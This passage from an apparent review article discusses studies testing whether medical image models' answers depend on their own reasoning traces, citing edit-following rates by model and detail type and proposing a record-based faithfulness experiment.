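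Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, found that answers depended much more on the trace. They asked two medical image models about X-rays and other scans, changed one clinical detail in the model's own reasoning and had it answer immediately. The answer followed the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the reasoning without changing any facts altered at most 3.3% of answers. When the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, the models followed it less often, in 33.3% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 55.9% for MedGemma.

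The different set-ups probably explain much of the disagreement. The models that Bhowal and colleagues tested wrote short traces, averaging 11 and 30 words, so the edited detail was often almost the answer itself. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the edited trace says it isn't, "no" is the natural answer. The model also had no room to notice and correct the mistake.

How much the answers depended on the trace varied greatly with the kind of detail edited. When the edit changed whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med's answers followed it in 86.0% of cases and MedGemma's in 74.3%. For edits to left and right, the rates were 17.2% and 47.4%, although there were only 29 and 38 such cases. An average over all details would hide this difference, which would matter to a surgeon because a trace could name the correct side while the answer relied on something else.

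### What clinical studies have not tested

In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues identify Afolabi and colleagues' work as the only clinical study that removes reasoning steps to see whether they matter. The review is not exhaustive and doesn't cite the two studies that edited questions and traces. Those two studies narrow the gap the review describes, but their main results also come from questions with a fixed set of answers.

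Doctors more often write free text about patients whose records grow over years. Jiang and colleagues found no test of faithfulness for that kind of reasoning, and no clinical study that traces the effect of a written step through a model's internal computation. In a patient's record, unlike in an exam question, a later entry may cancel an earlier one. Suppose a note from 2019 lists a penicillin allergy and a test in 2024 rules it out. A trace with a complete findings section would list both entries and might then recommend penicillin. A researcher could reverse the 2024 result in the record and check whether the recommendation changes, then restore the result and reverse only the trace's statement of it. The first edit would show whether the model uses the record, and the second whether it uses what it wrote about the record.
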